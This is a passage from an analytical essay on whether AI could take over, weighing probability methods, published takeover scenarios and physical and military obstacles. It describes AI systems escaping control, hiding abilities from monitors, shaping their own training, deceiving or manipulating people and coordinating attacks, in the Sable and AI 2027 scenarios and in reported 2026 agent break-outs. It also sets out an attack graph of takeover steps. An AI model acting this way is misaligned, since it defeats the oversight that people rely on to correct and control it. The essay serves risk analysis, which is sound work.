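Either method can produce almost any answer if the inputs are slightly off. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that slightly underestimating the probability of each requirement in a long list makes the combined probability far too low, while slightly overestimating each route in a long list makes it far too high. For example, if each of ten routes had a 1 percent chance and someone estimated 3 percent, they would get a total of 26 percent instead of just under 10. People are bad at telling 1 percent from 3 percent, especially for things that have never happened.

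### When the obstacles share a cause

Both calculations assume independence, which is usually their worst assumption. An AI clever enough to get past one obstacle is probably clever enough to get past the next.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the capability gap is large. If it is, the AI overcomes each of five obstacles with probability 0.95. If it isn't, the AI overcomes each with probability 0.3. Someone who looks at any one obstacle without knowing the size of the gap will put the AI's chance at

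0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.495

or almost exactly a coin flip. Multiplying five of these gives 0.495^5, about 3 percent. But the AI faces all five obstacles in the same world, where the gap is either large or not, so the correct calculation is

0.3 × 0.95^5 + 0.7 × 0.3^5 = 0.234

The true figure is about 23 percent, nearly eight times as high. The reason is easier to see one obstacle at a time:

| Obstacle | Chance that the gap is large, given that the AI has overcome all the earlier obstacles | Chance that the AI overcomes this one |
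|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 50% |
| Second | 58% | 67% |
| Third | 81% | 83% |
| Fourth | 93% | 91% |
| Fifth | 98% | 94% |

Each success is evidence that the gap is large, so it makes the next success more likely. Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 23 percent again. A critic who gives the AI a 50 percent chance at every obstacle ignores the evidence from the four it has already overcome by the time it reaches the fifth.

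A shared cause can also be human, such as the disagreement that could determine the outcome at all five checkpoints that Swoboda and colleagues discussed.

The example doesn't show that the true probability of takeover is near 23 percent. More than 99 percent of that total comes from the case where the gap is large, so the result mostly reflects the assumed 30 percent chance of a large gap. If that chance is only 5 percent, the same calculation gives about 4 percent. A sceptic can therefore accept that the obstacles share a cause and still reach a low number, but has to argue that a large gap is unlikely rather than list more obstacles.

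Overcoming one obstacle could also make the next one harder. Steckler points out that removing the physical bottlenecks to a military takeover would take a long time, during which the world would become more alert to the danger. If an AI's early successes put its opponents on guard, multiplying separate estimates for each obstacle would overstate the scenario's probability.

Shared causes weaken the defenders' sum as well. Take the ten routes again, each with a 3 percent chance, but suppose that each works 10 percent of the time if the gap is large and never works otherwise. Each route still has a 3 percent chance overall (0.3 × 0.1). The chance that at least one succeeds is now

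0.3 × (1 − 0.9^10) = 0.195

or about 20 percent instead of 26. The difference grows with the number of routes. A hundred independent routes at 3 percent would make takeover 95 percent likely, but a hundred that all need a large gap can never bring the total above 30 percent. At the extreme, where a single unknown fact decides whether all the routes work or none do, a hundred routes are worth no more than one. A defender who keeps thinking of new routes may have found many versions of the same one.

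### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to put numbers on such an argument is a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the danger into six claims about what will be true by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power would allow it to do.
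2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
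6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each claim given the ones before it, and arrived at about 5 percent overall. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10 percent. Only the fifth claim is about whether AI would win a contest with human institutions. Someone sure that a misaligned superintelligence would win could still accept the 5 percent estimate if they doubted anyone would build one by 2070.

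The overall probability can double when the probability of each claim rises only slightly. If all six claims had the same probability, 61 percent for each would give 5 percent overall, and 68 percent would give 10. In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith said that entering low or high estimates for the claims moved the total between about 0.1 and 40 percent, and that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

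Some readers thought the method itself had pushed the number down. Yudkowsky uses the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for breaking an event into stages, giving each a probability, multiplying them, and presenting the small result as a discovery. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50 percent chance, which comes to about 2 percent overall. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent, and he went on to win the nomination.

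Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such results. People forget to assume, at each stage, that all the earlier stages happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, and multiplying those over enough stages makes any outcome look unlikely. The first mistake is hard to avoid even for someone who knows about it, because imagining a surprise rarely changes our minds as much as experiencing one. The third is hard to avoid for anyone who has learned to fear overconfidence. In the five-obstacle example, the right probability for the last obstacle is 94 percent, and few people would be willing to give an estimate that high.

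Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds of reviving frozen bodies as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities did depend on the earlier stages, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more evidence about how well the method works before anyone called it a fallacy. A reader who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

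Carlsmith similarly answered that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires, and he had added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, but doubted that such cases made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be double what the six premises give. The Alignment Newsletter therefore treated his 5 percent as a lower bound. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raised a separate concern, that asking how a catastrophe could come about makes safety look like the default. Asking how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely might produce higher estimates of the risk.

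It is fair to charge a calculation like Marcus's with the fallacy, because it assumes independence. The charge is much less damaging to Carlsmith, who made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, though he may still not have adjusted the later numbers enough. He thought that people who rejected his total mostly disagreed with him about particular premises, and would do better to argue about those. That seems right, because once the probabilities are conditional and the alternatives are included, the total follows from the estimates by multiplication.

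### Mapping subgoals in place of one story

If any single story is improbable and a list of routes repeats the same steps, it might help to draw each step once and show how the steps connect. Morgan S (2026) proposed this in *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, posted on LessWrong on 28 November. Computer security specialists use attack graphs to show which intermediate goals an intruder could reach and which further goals each one makes possible. A story with five stages and three options at each could go 243 different ways (3^5), but a graph of it needs only 15 subgoals.

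Morgan S starts the graph with a small number of AI copies running unmonitored inside the developer's company. The AI could then expand to more of the company's computers and get access to the internet. That could let it obtain money, unpublished scientific information, more computing power and hidden access to infrastructure. The graph ends with a weapon that gives the AI a decisive advantage over humans. To build one, it would need human helpers or machines it could control.

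The graph also has shortcuts. A wildly superintelligent AI might skip most of the steps by inventing technology that humans don't understand. An AI that could safely build a more capable successor might skip them too. An AI already in charge of a robot army would need to do little more than disable its off switch. Morgan S separates an AI's intelligence from the physical resources it starts with, because an AI needs less intelligence to take over if people have already given it more of those resources. Morgan S hopes a graph will help people recognise the first AI systems capable of takeover.

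A graph makes some shared causes visible, because many routes may pass through the same subgoal. Suppose every route begins with escaping notice inside the company, which has a 30 percent chance of success, and ten separate branches follow, each with a 10 percent chance. The overall chance of success is about 20 percent, as in the earlier sum. Blocking one branch completely lowers it to about 18 percent, while halving the chance of the first step lowers it to about 10 percent.

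Those numbers are invented, and Morgan S doesn't offer any. Morgan S calls it "safe to assume" that an AI could expand inside the company, given what AI hackers have already done, and openly guesses at the final weapon. The risk of detection while recruiting human helpers "seems hard to quantify", Morgan S says, although much of the dispute about human institutions depends on that risk. The post describes only the AI's steps, not how defenders would change the graph once they noticed something. Morgan S expects that a strong superintelligence under tight control would break out and win, but admits that less can be said about how.

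Assigning a probability to each link would not be enough to fix this. An AI that had got through the first few links would probably be better than expected at the rest, so each probability would have to depend on the path the AI had already taken.

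## The scenarios that have been written and how critics received them

Since at least 2008, people in the doom camp have published step-by-step accounts of how a superintelligence would destroy humanity. Marcus wrote that nobody in that camp had explained this with any sophistication, and he may be right. The accounts differ on what a takeover would require. In some, an AI invents new technology, while in others it relies on enormous numbers of copies of itself or on the trust of governments. In the most recent kind, a takeover can happen without any plot.

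### Machines the size of bacteria

Yudkowsky published an early version of the most notorious scenario in a 2008 book chapter. People usually argue about the version in his June 2022 post "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". In this scenario, a superintelligence with internet access designs molecules that no human could. It gets people to produce them without knowing whom they are working for, and the molecules assemble into a microscopic factory. The factory makes machines the size of bacteria that copy themselves, spread around the world unnoticed and then kill everyone at the same moment. Human institutions don't respond because nobody knows about the threat.

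Yudkowsky called this a lower bound because he had thought of it himself, and a superintelligence should be able to do at least as well. That argument works only if the machines are possible and the AI could get from a design to a working product without years of failed experiments.

In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a background in computational physics, examined the science behind the machines, which Yudkowsky had called "diamondoid bacteria". titotal could not find researchers using that phrase. The nearest real field, which tries to build diamond-like structures atom by atom, was tiny and almost entirely theoretical. Its main experimental project had some success with silicon but never built anything out of diamond. titotal concluded that such machines were probably decades away, and that an AI trying to develop them would need a lot of laboratory work, which people might notice.

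Someone could answer that a superintelligence wouldn't need decades. Living cells also prove that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but they don't show that anyone could build far tougher ones in secret on the first few attempts. titotal's criticism doesn't rule out an AI takeover by other means, but it does mean that Yudkowsky's example can't serve as a lower bound until somebody shows that it would work.

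The 2008 version began with an AI working out how proteins fold, and that part has held up well. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold became very good at predicting the shapes of single proteins. Yudkowsky's record on nanotechnology is otherwise poor. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That was a separate prediction, so it counts against his dates more than against this scenario. Shariatmadari adds that a person can be overconfident and inconsistent and still be right.

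### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, tried to make the case without relying on exotic technology or superhuman intelligence. In "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022), he argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could win by numbers alone. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

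Round numbers show where such a figure comes from. If training takes 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 operations per second, the same computation would pay for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of work, or about 320 million years. Karnofsky pointed out that several hundred million workers would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He based the estimate on Cotra's earlier research into how much computation human-level AI might need, which was very uncertain. If each copy needed 100 times as much, there would be about 3 million of them.

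In Karnofsky's account, the copies earn or steal money, break into computers, recruit human helpers and buy more hardware. They set up a base where people can't switch them off and build up their strength there until they can defeat everyone else. In this essay he argued only that AI systems could do this if they worked together, not that they would want to.

Karnofsky's scenario depends mostly on the AI copies having a base where they can keep running. A company running 300 million copies in its own data centres can turn them off, and copies that escape have to find other computers. If they found a thousandth of the capacity, only 300,000 could run at once. That would still be a very large organisation, but it would no longer rival a big country's workforce, and it would have to grow while people were looking for it. Karnofsky's numbers show how strong the copies would be if they had the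 computers, but they don't show how the copies would keep them.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. *AI 2027* drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. It was a sequel to his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like". He had meant to continue that post up to human-level AI, but he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

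The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own AI research and so improves its systems faster and faster. Its staff find evidence that the latest system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to stop using it, while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals and becomes a trusted adviser to the company and the government.

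The United States and China then rapidly build robot factories and weapons on the advice of their AI systems. These systems negotiate a peace and create a new AI, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will enforce the peace. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills humanity, mainly with a biological weapon, because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

Consensus-1 controls the factories and the robots long before the killing, so a reader can reject the killing and still accept the loss of control. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that such stories rush through the extinction in two or three vague paragraphs, and Marcus objected that vivid detail made the scenario seem more likely than it was. Neither objection weakens the committee scene much.

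That scene is the most important part of the scenario, and it is a direct reply to the claim that humans would simply stop a dangerous AI. The officials notice the danger and have the power to act, but they don't because they are afraid of losing a race. In the other ending, they decide to slow down, and humans keep control. In the scenario, then, the outcome depends on one decision by a small group of people. Readers don't need to know anything about biology or rockets to judge whether real officials would behave this way.

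### Sable

In "One Extinction Scenario", Part II of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and sets it to work overnight on difficult mathematics. AI in Context made a video version, and its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the abilities that set Sable apart. Sable has a long-term memory, does most of its reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read, and gets better the more machines it runs on, as if 200,000 brains shared their memories.

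Those abilities let Sable do a great deal of thinking. It produces a hundred numerical thoughts per second on each of 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, more than a trillion in total. Even if each were worth only one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think them all.

Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape and tested its safeguards on earlier models. But overnight Sable's way of thinking changes so much that an alarm fails to go off. Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it fills its reasoning with the thoughts it wants later versions to have. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention.

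Copies of Sable later escape the company's control, acquire money and human helpers, and interfere with the development of other AIs. Sable builds a specialised version of itself for biomedicine. An engineered pandemic then makes people depend on AI for treatments and for the work that the sick and dead used to do. Sable eventually has the machines and knowledge to manage without humans, and its subsequent actions kill everyone.

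The scenario depends most on the first night, when Sable becomes far more capable than anything its developers have tested. If its abilities had grown over a year of public releases, people would have had many chances to catch an attempt to hide them. AI in Context tried to reduce this dependence in its retelling by making Sable much like a scaled-up version of current models. This Sable reasons in ordinary words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. These changes make the start easier to believe, but they also let the developers read more of Sable's reasoning.

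In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander noted that the book presents the story as just an example. Although he had helped write a takeover scenario himself, he thought the sudden leap made this one sound more like science fiction than it needed to. In *More Was Possible*, Collier wrote that the whole book was full of examples that "don't quite make sense" and premises it never fully explained. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a harsher essay from the AI company Mechanize, complained that a reader who expected evidence would find vague theory and parables, with a third of the book devoted to a fictional AI.

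Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that they never offered the Sable story as evidence. But if it is only an illustration, a coherent plot should not make anyone more confident in the book's conclusion, just as a hole in the plot would not refute it.

### Losing control without a battle

In the scenarios so far, an AI seeks control. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors dropped that assumption in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argued that institutions serve people partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, those institutions have less reason to do what people want.

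Losses in one area then speed up losses in another. People whose labour nobody needs have less money and political influence. AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, which changes what people ask for. In the end, AI runs an efficient state in which citizens have no effective say, and they can't reverse the change because they have also lost their say in every institution they might use to do so. This counts as a takeover if AI systems end up in control, even though none of them planned it.

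Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a similar slow loss in "What Failure Looks Like" (2019). In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 version, lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. None of these accounts has a decisive battle, so the strength of armies and security teams hardly matters.

The argument depends most on people not stopping the process while they still can. Kulveit and his co-authors largely blame competition, because a company or country that refuses to hand work to AI falls behind those that don't. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. In the scenarios by Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although the history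 of technology is full of conflict over its use. A related model of AI improving itself even assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect. Depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and fear of superintelligence could similarly transform politics before anyone builds it. The reaction to Coxon's posts, which were about systems that did not exist yet, was a small example.

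This is a good objection to the claim that slow disempowerment will happen if current trends continue. It is a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, since people can resist and lose. Strikes and tax revolts work because someone needs the workers and the taxes, so people who resist after AI has replaced most workers would have much less bargaining power. Jedlička concludes that more futures are possible than these authors allow, and that some include major social conflict.

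### Too familiar or too strange

People who explain AI risk to the public often say that listeners dismiss whatever answer they give. If they describe something familiar, such as an AI breaking into weapons systems or deceiving a laboratory, listeners suggest disconnecting the weapons or regulating the laboratories and consider the matter closed. If they describe something unfamiliar, listeners call it magic. If they say that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do, they sound evasive.

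The bind is real, and Yudkowsky's tiny machines are an example of its second half. He and Soares answer the charge of magic by asking readers to imagine an Aztec warrior who hears that the strangers have sticks that can kill from a distance. The warrior would be wrong to dismiss the report just because he had never seen such a weapon. However, guns played only a small part in the conquest of Mexico. An Aztec who worried about hostage-taking and neighbours who hated the empire would have been closer to the truth, and both dangers were already familiar.

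The bind explains why no single scenario convinces everyone, but it doesn't justify vagueness. When a listener proposes a defence, the writer can continue the story by saying who would pay for it, whether anyone is using it, and what the AI would try next. When OpenAI's agents escaped, for instance, the company had a better monitoring system that it wasn't using. The listener has also conceded that the route might work without a defence, so the conversation has made progress even if the writer feels defeated.

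Strange technology calls for a different kind of explanation, covering which physical facts allow it, how many experiments it would take, and what those experiments would look like from outside. titotal worked through some of these questions for Yudkowsky's machines and got a discouraging answer. Critics can fairly call a technology "magic" if nobody has done this work, but not merely because it is new.

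A writer may have good reason to be vague about weapons, since the details could help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to the people in the story. The committee scene in *AI 2027* contains nothing dangerous, and readers can learn more about human institutions from it than from any description of a virus. Many scenarios give the least detail about people, though neither the bind nor secrecy requires this.

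*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the stages that a catastrophe would have to pass through: a dangerous process begins, it has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, and then recovery fails as well. Each transition needs its own argument. This approach is harder to dismiss than a single story, because ruling out one route to catastrophe doesn't settle the question. But it is also much less concrete, so it probably wouldn't satisfy someone who asked for a specific scenario.

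### How the scenarios have aged

Anyone can check a scenario with dates in it. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. The progress they could measure had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had forecast. They had expected the best model to score 85 percent on a standard programming test by the middle of the year, but it scored 74.5 percent.

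At that pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, not during 2027. They thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 was more likely, because computing power and staff would grow more slowly. One of their measures, how much AI speeds up AI research, was behind schedule in February. The story had it reaching 1.9 times by the end of 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which suggests that this measure is no longer behind, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

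In August, the same group slightly shortened its forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another update the group published after METR's report. It also reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. These forecasters are well informed, but their forecasts are mostly about how soon very capable AI will arrive, with little about whether it would beat anyone.

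Lifland and Kokotajlo also wrongly imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, an error that matters to the plot. The leading American companies turned out to be within about two months of each other. With several companies nearly level, a single committee could not end the race by voting to slow down. However, no one AI would have such a long head start.

The Sable story has no timetable, so nobody can grade it in the same way. For the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state by March, and that OpenAI's agents, during their break-outs that summer, argued among themselves, chose leaders and sometimes sacrificed themselves for the group. They also described a similar incident in which Anthropic's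 AI manipulated people.

AI agents did break out and organise, and quickly, though some readers in 2025 had found this far-fetched. But OpenAI's agents were not much like Sable. They were many separate runs, more like Karnofsky's copies than one vast mind, and they barely tried to hide from people.

AI now also has the mathematical ability that the book gave Sable. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, fourteen months after the book came out, and nobody kept it secret. It is harder to check whether an AI would conceal such an ability as part of a long plan, because successful concealment would leave no visible evidence.

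Setting the scenarios' main steps beside the events of 2026 shows how uneven the evidence is:

| Step | State of the evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of this |
| Agents get out of the systems meant to contain them | OpenAI's agents did so repeatedly from May |
| Copies cooperate without permission | About 1,200 shared a message board, and some 700 joined an attack |
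| People keep using a system after warning signs | OpenAI let its tests continue after an alarm in June, but stopped using the main model responsible in July |
| Copies survive where their developer can't reach them | OpenAI's agents were still on computers that people could shut down |
| AI defeats a government that is trying to stop it | Untested |
| AI runs factories and power stations without people | Untested |

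The first three steps are about how AI behaves, and events have supported them on a small scale. The fourth is about people, and the evidence is mixed. The last three are about beating humanity or doing without it, and no event in 2026 came close to testing them. Sienicki and Sienicki write that "Evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway."

It can still make the next step slightly more likely. How much anyone should change their mind depends on which steps they doubted. A sceptic who thought AI agents would never conspire or break out has lost the main reason for doubt, while Archer, who doubted only that a hostile superintelligence could reach everyone, has learned almost nothing new.

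## Physical and military obstacles to a takeover

Many critics care most about the untested steps, in which an AI defeats a government and keeps factories and power stations running without people. There is a strong case that the details matter most here, because an AI needs weapons, machines, electricity and people who do what it wants to get control, and being clever doesn't supply any of them. An argument that skips over how the AI gets them leaves out how a capability gap turns into a takeover.

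Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, objects to the chess analogy because a chess player can make a good move as soon as they think of it, while in the physical world somebody has to haul the materials, and other people may see the preparations and interfere. Kaveh thinks people who write extinction scenarios have extended the idea of hacking from computers to physical objects.

A physical or military obstacle might stop a takeover or only delay one. It might also prevent human extinction but not a loss of human control.

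### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's 2025 study of extinction worked through such details unusually thoroughly. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario "in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They then worked out how an AI might exploit each of three dangers that people already regard as existential.

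| Route | Why some people would probably survive | What the AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too spread out, and the ash and fallout would not make the whole planet uninhabitable | Control of more than 12,000 warheads in nine countries, which would probably still not be enough |
| Engineered disease | Some communities would isolate themselves | An almost total death rate, rapid worldwide spread and a way of reaching the isolated communities |
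| Climate change | People could move, if necessary to the poles | Hidden production of a few hundred million tonnes of gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide |

If each of 12,000 warheads killed half a million people, far more than most of them could, two billion people would still be alive. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 people out of eight billion, the disease would have to kill all but one in every two million.

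Even so, the researchers judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat, and they could not rule out the climate route. Vermeer notes that the gases needed would weigh less than the plastic people produce in a year, but production on that scale would still be hard to hide. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and that countries had agreed to stop making, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Other scientists later traced much of the rise to eastern China. An AI would have to hide more than 10,000 times as much. However, the rise had begun several years before anyone reported it, so this kind of monitoring works but is slow.

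Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people afterwards. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally. On whether AI will kill us all, he says, "It is not absurd to say it could."

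This is a more open conclusion than the article's main message, that extinction would be very hard to cause. It also barely challenges the original hypothesis, because nobody could show "conclusively" that an AI would succeed at something that has never happened. The findings on each route are more useful than the conclusion about the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarised them as meaning that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could do considerable damage if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

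An AI that wanted only control would need much less than one that wanted human extinction. It would still have to meet two of Vermeer's four requirements, controlling important physical systems and recruiting helpers while hiding its aims, but it could keep relying on people. The size and spread of the human population therefore make extinction much harder but do very little to prevent a takeover.

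### Control takes fewer deaths than extinction

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, makes a similar point with an example from the Second World War. When German aircraft bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. Conquerors usually show enough strength to convince people that resistance is pointless, without killing everyone.

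The example is less favourable to an AI than the ratio suggests. The German army was already deep inside the Netherlands, and its commanders threatened to bomb Utrecht next. After the surrender, Germany needed soldiers to hold the country and Dutch officials to keep running it. An AI with no army could kill the same number of people and get no surrender. The occupation also ended after five years, whereas a takeover is permanent by definition.

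The Observatory's main objection still holds. An AI with permanent control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so if it wanted everyone dead, the remote communities that survived a pandemic in RAND's analysis would only delay extinction. A reader complained that this "moves the goalpost", since RAND had deliberately studied only direct ways of killing everyone. That is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't justify citing the study as evidence against takeover.

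The same reply points to a part of the full RAND report that Vermeer's article leaves out. The researchers took seriously the possibility that an AI might deceive people with authority over nuclear weapons, or gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems. They did not count either as an extinction risk, because they thought some people would survive a nuclear winter. An AI seeking control might avoid nuclear war anyway, since the war would destroy many of the data centres and power stations the AI needed.

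### A million robots a month

An AI that wanted to do without people would eventually need machines to replace them. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a LessWrong contributor suggests that these would probably include humanoid robots, mainly to operate machinery built for people. The AI could then use existing factories without redesigning them. The contributor also thinks the AI would be most vulnerable to attack while it was building this robotic infrastructure.

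Today's robots are not capable enough to carry out a takeover. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that almost all visible AI progress is in work that can be done inside a computer. Robotics companies mostly show their machines in test facilities and demonstration videos, and a video may show the only success in 100 attempts. According to The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era*, AI-powered robots still struggle with tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. A superintelligence might write much better control software, but it would still need good mechanical hands and a lot of testing.

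Kokotajlo and his co-authors were aware of this problem when they wrote *AI 2027*. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said physical infrastructure would be the main bottleneck once AI reaches human level inside data centres, and predicted that a rapid transformation of the economy would overcome it. He and his co-authors have suggested that converted car factories could produce about a million robots a month within roughly a year of superintelligence.

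Kaveh objects that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. For the robots themselves, weight isn't much of a problem. At 70 kilograms each, a million robots a month would weigh 70,000 tonnes. The world's carmakers already make around 90 million vehicles a year, or more than 11 million tonnes a month if the average vehicle weighs 1.5 tonnes, so the robots would need less than 1 percent as much material. Precise motors, gears and sensors are a more serious bottleneck, because nobody makes nearly enough of them for a million humanoid robots a month.

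Even at the scenario's rate, eighteen months of production would give only 18 million robots. If they matched human workers and ran almost around the clock, they could do the work of roughly 70 million full-time employees, less than half the American workforce. That might be enough for an AI that didn't have to feed or house anybody, and robots could also help build more robots. But this assumes everything works the first time. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since pushed back their forecast for superintelligence by a year or more, so the scenario's 2030 ending would have to be later too.

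Kaveh also says that nobody could carry out a coordinated global operation without being caught preparing it. This objection works well against a secret build-up, but the build-up in *AI 2027* happens in the open. The American and Chinese governments order the factories because they fear each other, and people do much of the early work. Logistics can delay such a takeover, but nobody is trying to detect or stop the construction. Kaveh's objection is stronger against the scenario's final attack, which does need secrecy, though an AI that already ran the monitoring systems could hide its preparations much more easily.

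Kaveh argues against predictions of human extinction, especially within this decade, and makes a strong case. The same argument mostly supports a longer timetable for takeover, unless the AI has to do all the building in secret.

### Weapons that nobody can hack

Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company, says an AI could seize power by force only if it wanted to, it could defeat or deter armies, and people were careless enough to let it. He thinks the AI would need some combination of taking over existing weapons, building its own, and getting armed forces not to fight.

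The first looks very hard today. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in around 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships, and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is behind physical security, needs people to operate it and has no internet connection. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He thinks a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of the equipment in his charge, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

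He adds that today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, not the general-purpose models that people worry about. Someone also has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. Before an AI could take over the arsenal, the military would have to replace much of it with systems that could fight without human help.

Steckler doubts this would happen quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. Until 2019, part of the system for commanding America's nuclear forces relied on 8-inch floppy disks, which date from the 1970s. The A-10, an attack aircraft that entered service in 1975, was still flying in 2025, although the Air Force had called for a replacement in 1986.

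But the 1940s also provide a good example of a military changing quickly. The US Army still had horse cavalry when the United States entered the war, and its air forces dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. American factories built fewer than 20,000 military aircraft in 1941 and about 96,000 in 1944. Ukraine made very few drones before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and well over a million in 2024. The slow examples come mainly from periods when the military could safely wait. Steckler's opponents expect an arms race, in which the military might not feel safe waiting.

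The argument from equipment is also incomplete, because even a helicopter that nobody can hack needs fuel, spare parts, a target and an order to take off. An AI that controlled the software for supplies or intelligence could keep it on the ground, or have its crew attack the wrong people. Soldiers also have to know whom they are fighting, and they may be guarding the AI if it runs on computers that their government considers vital.

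An AI cannot directly seize today's arsenal because the equipment needs human operators. In the longer run, this only delays a direct seizure, and the length of the delay depends on what equipment armies choose to buy.

An AI building a new arsenal would face the same shortage of robots and parts, though Steckler notes that it might also persuade people to manufacture weapons for it. They may not need much persuading. Duncan (2026), in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, reports that a San Francisco company, Foundation, released footage in May of its humanoid robot loading a mortar. The robot moved gingerly, and a demonstration is far from a working army, but the company chose to build it without any AI asking. The manufacturing obstacle could well stop an AI acting alone, but it would only delay one that had willing human customers and suppliers.

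### How armies could come to depend on AI

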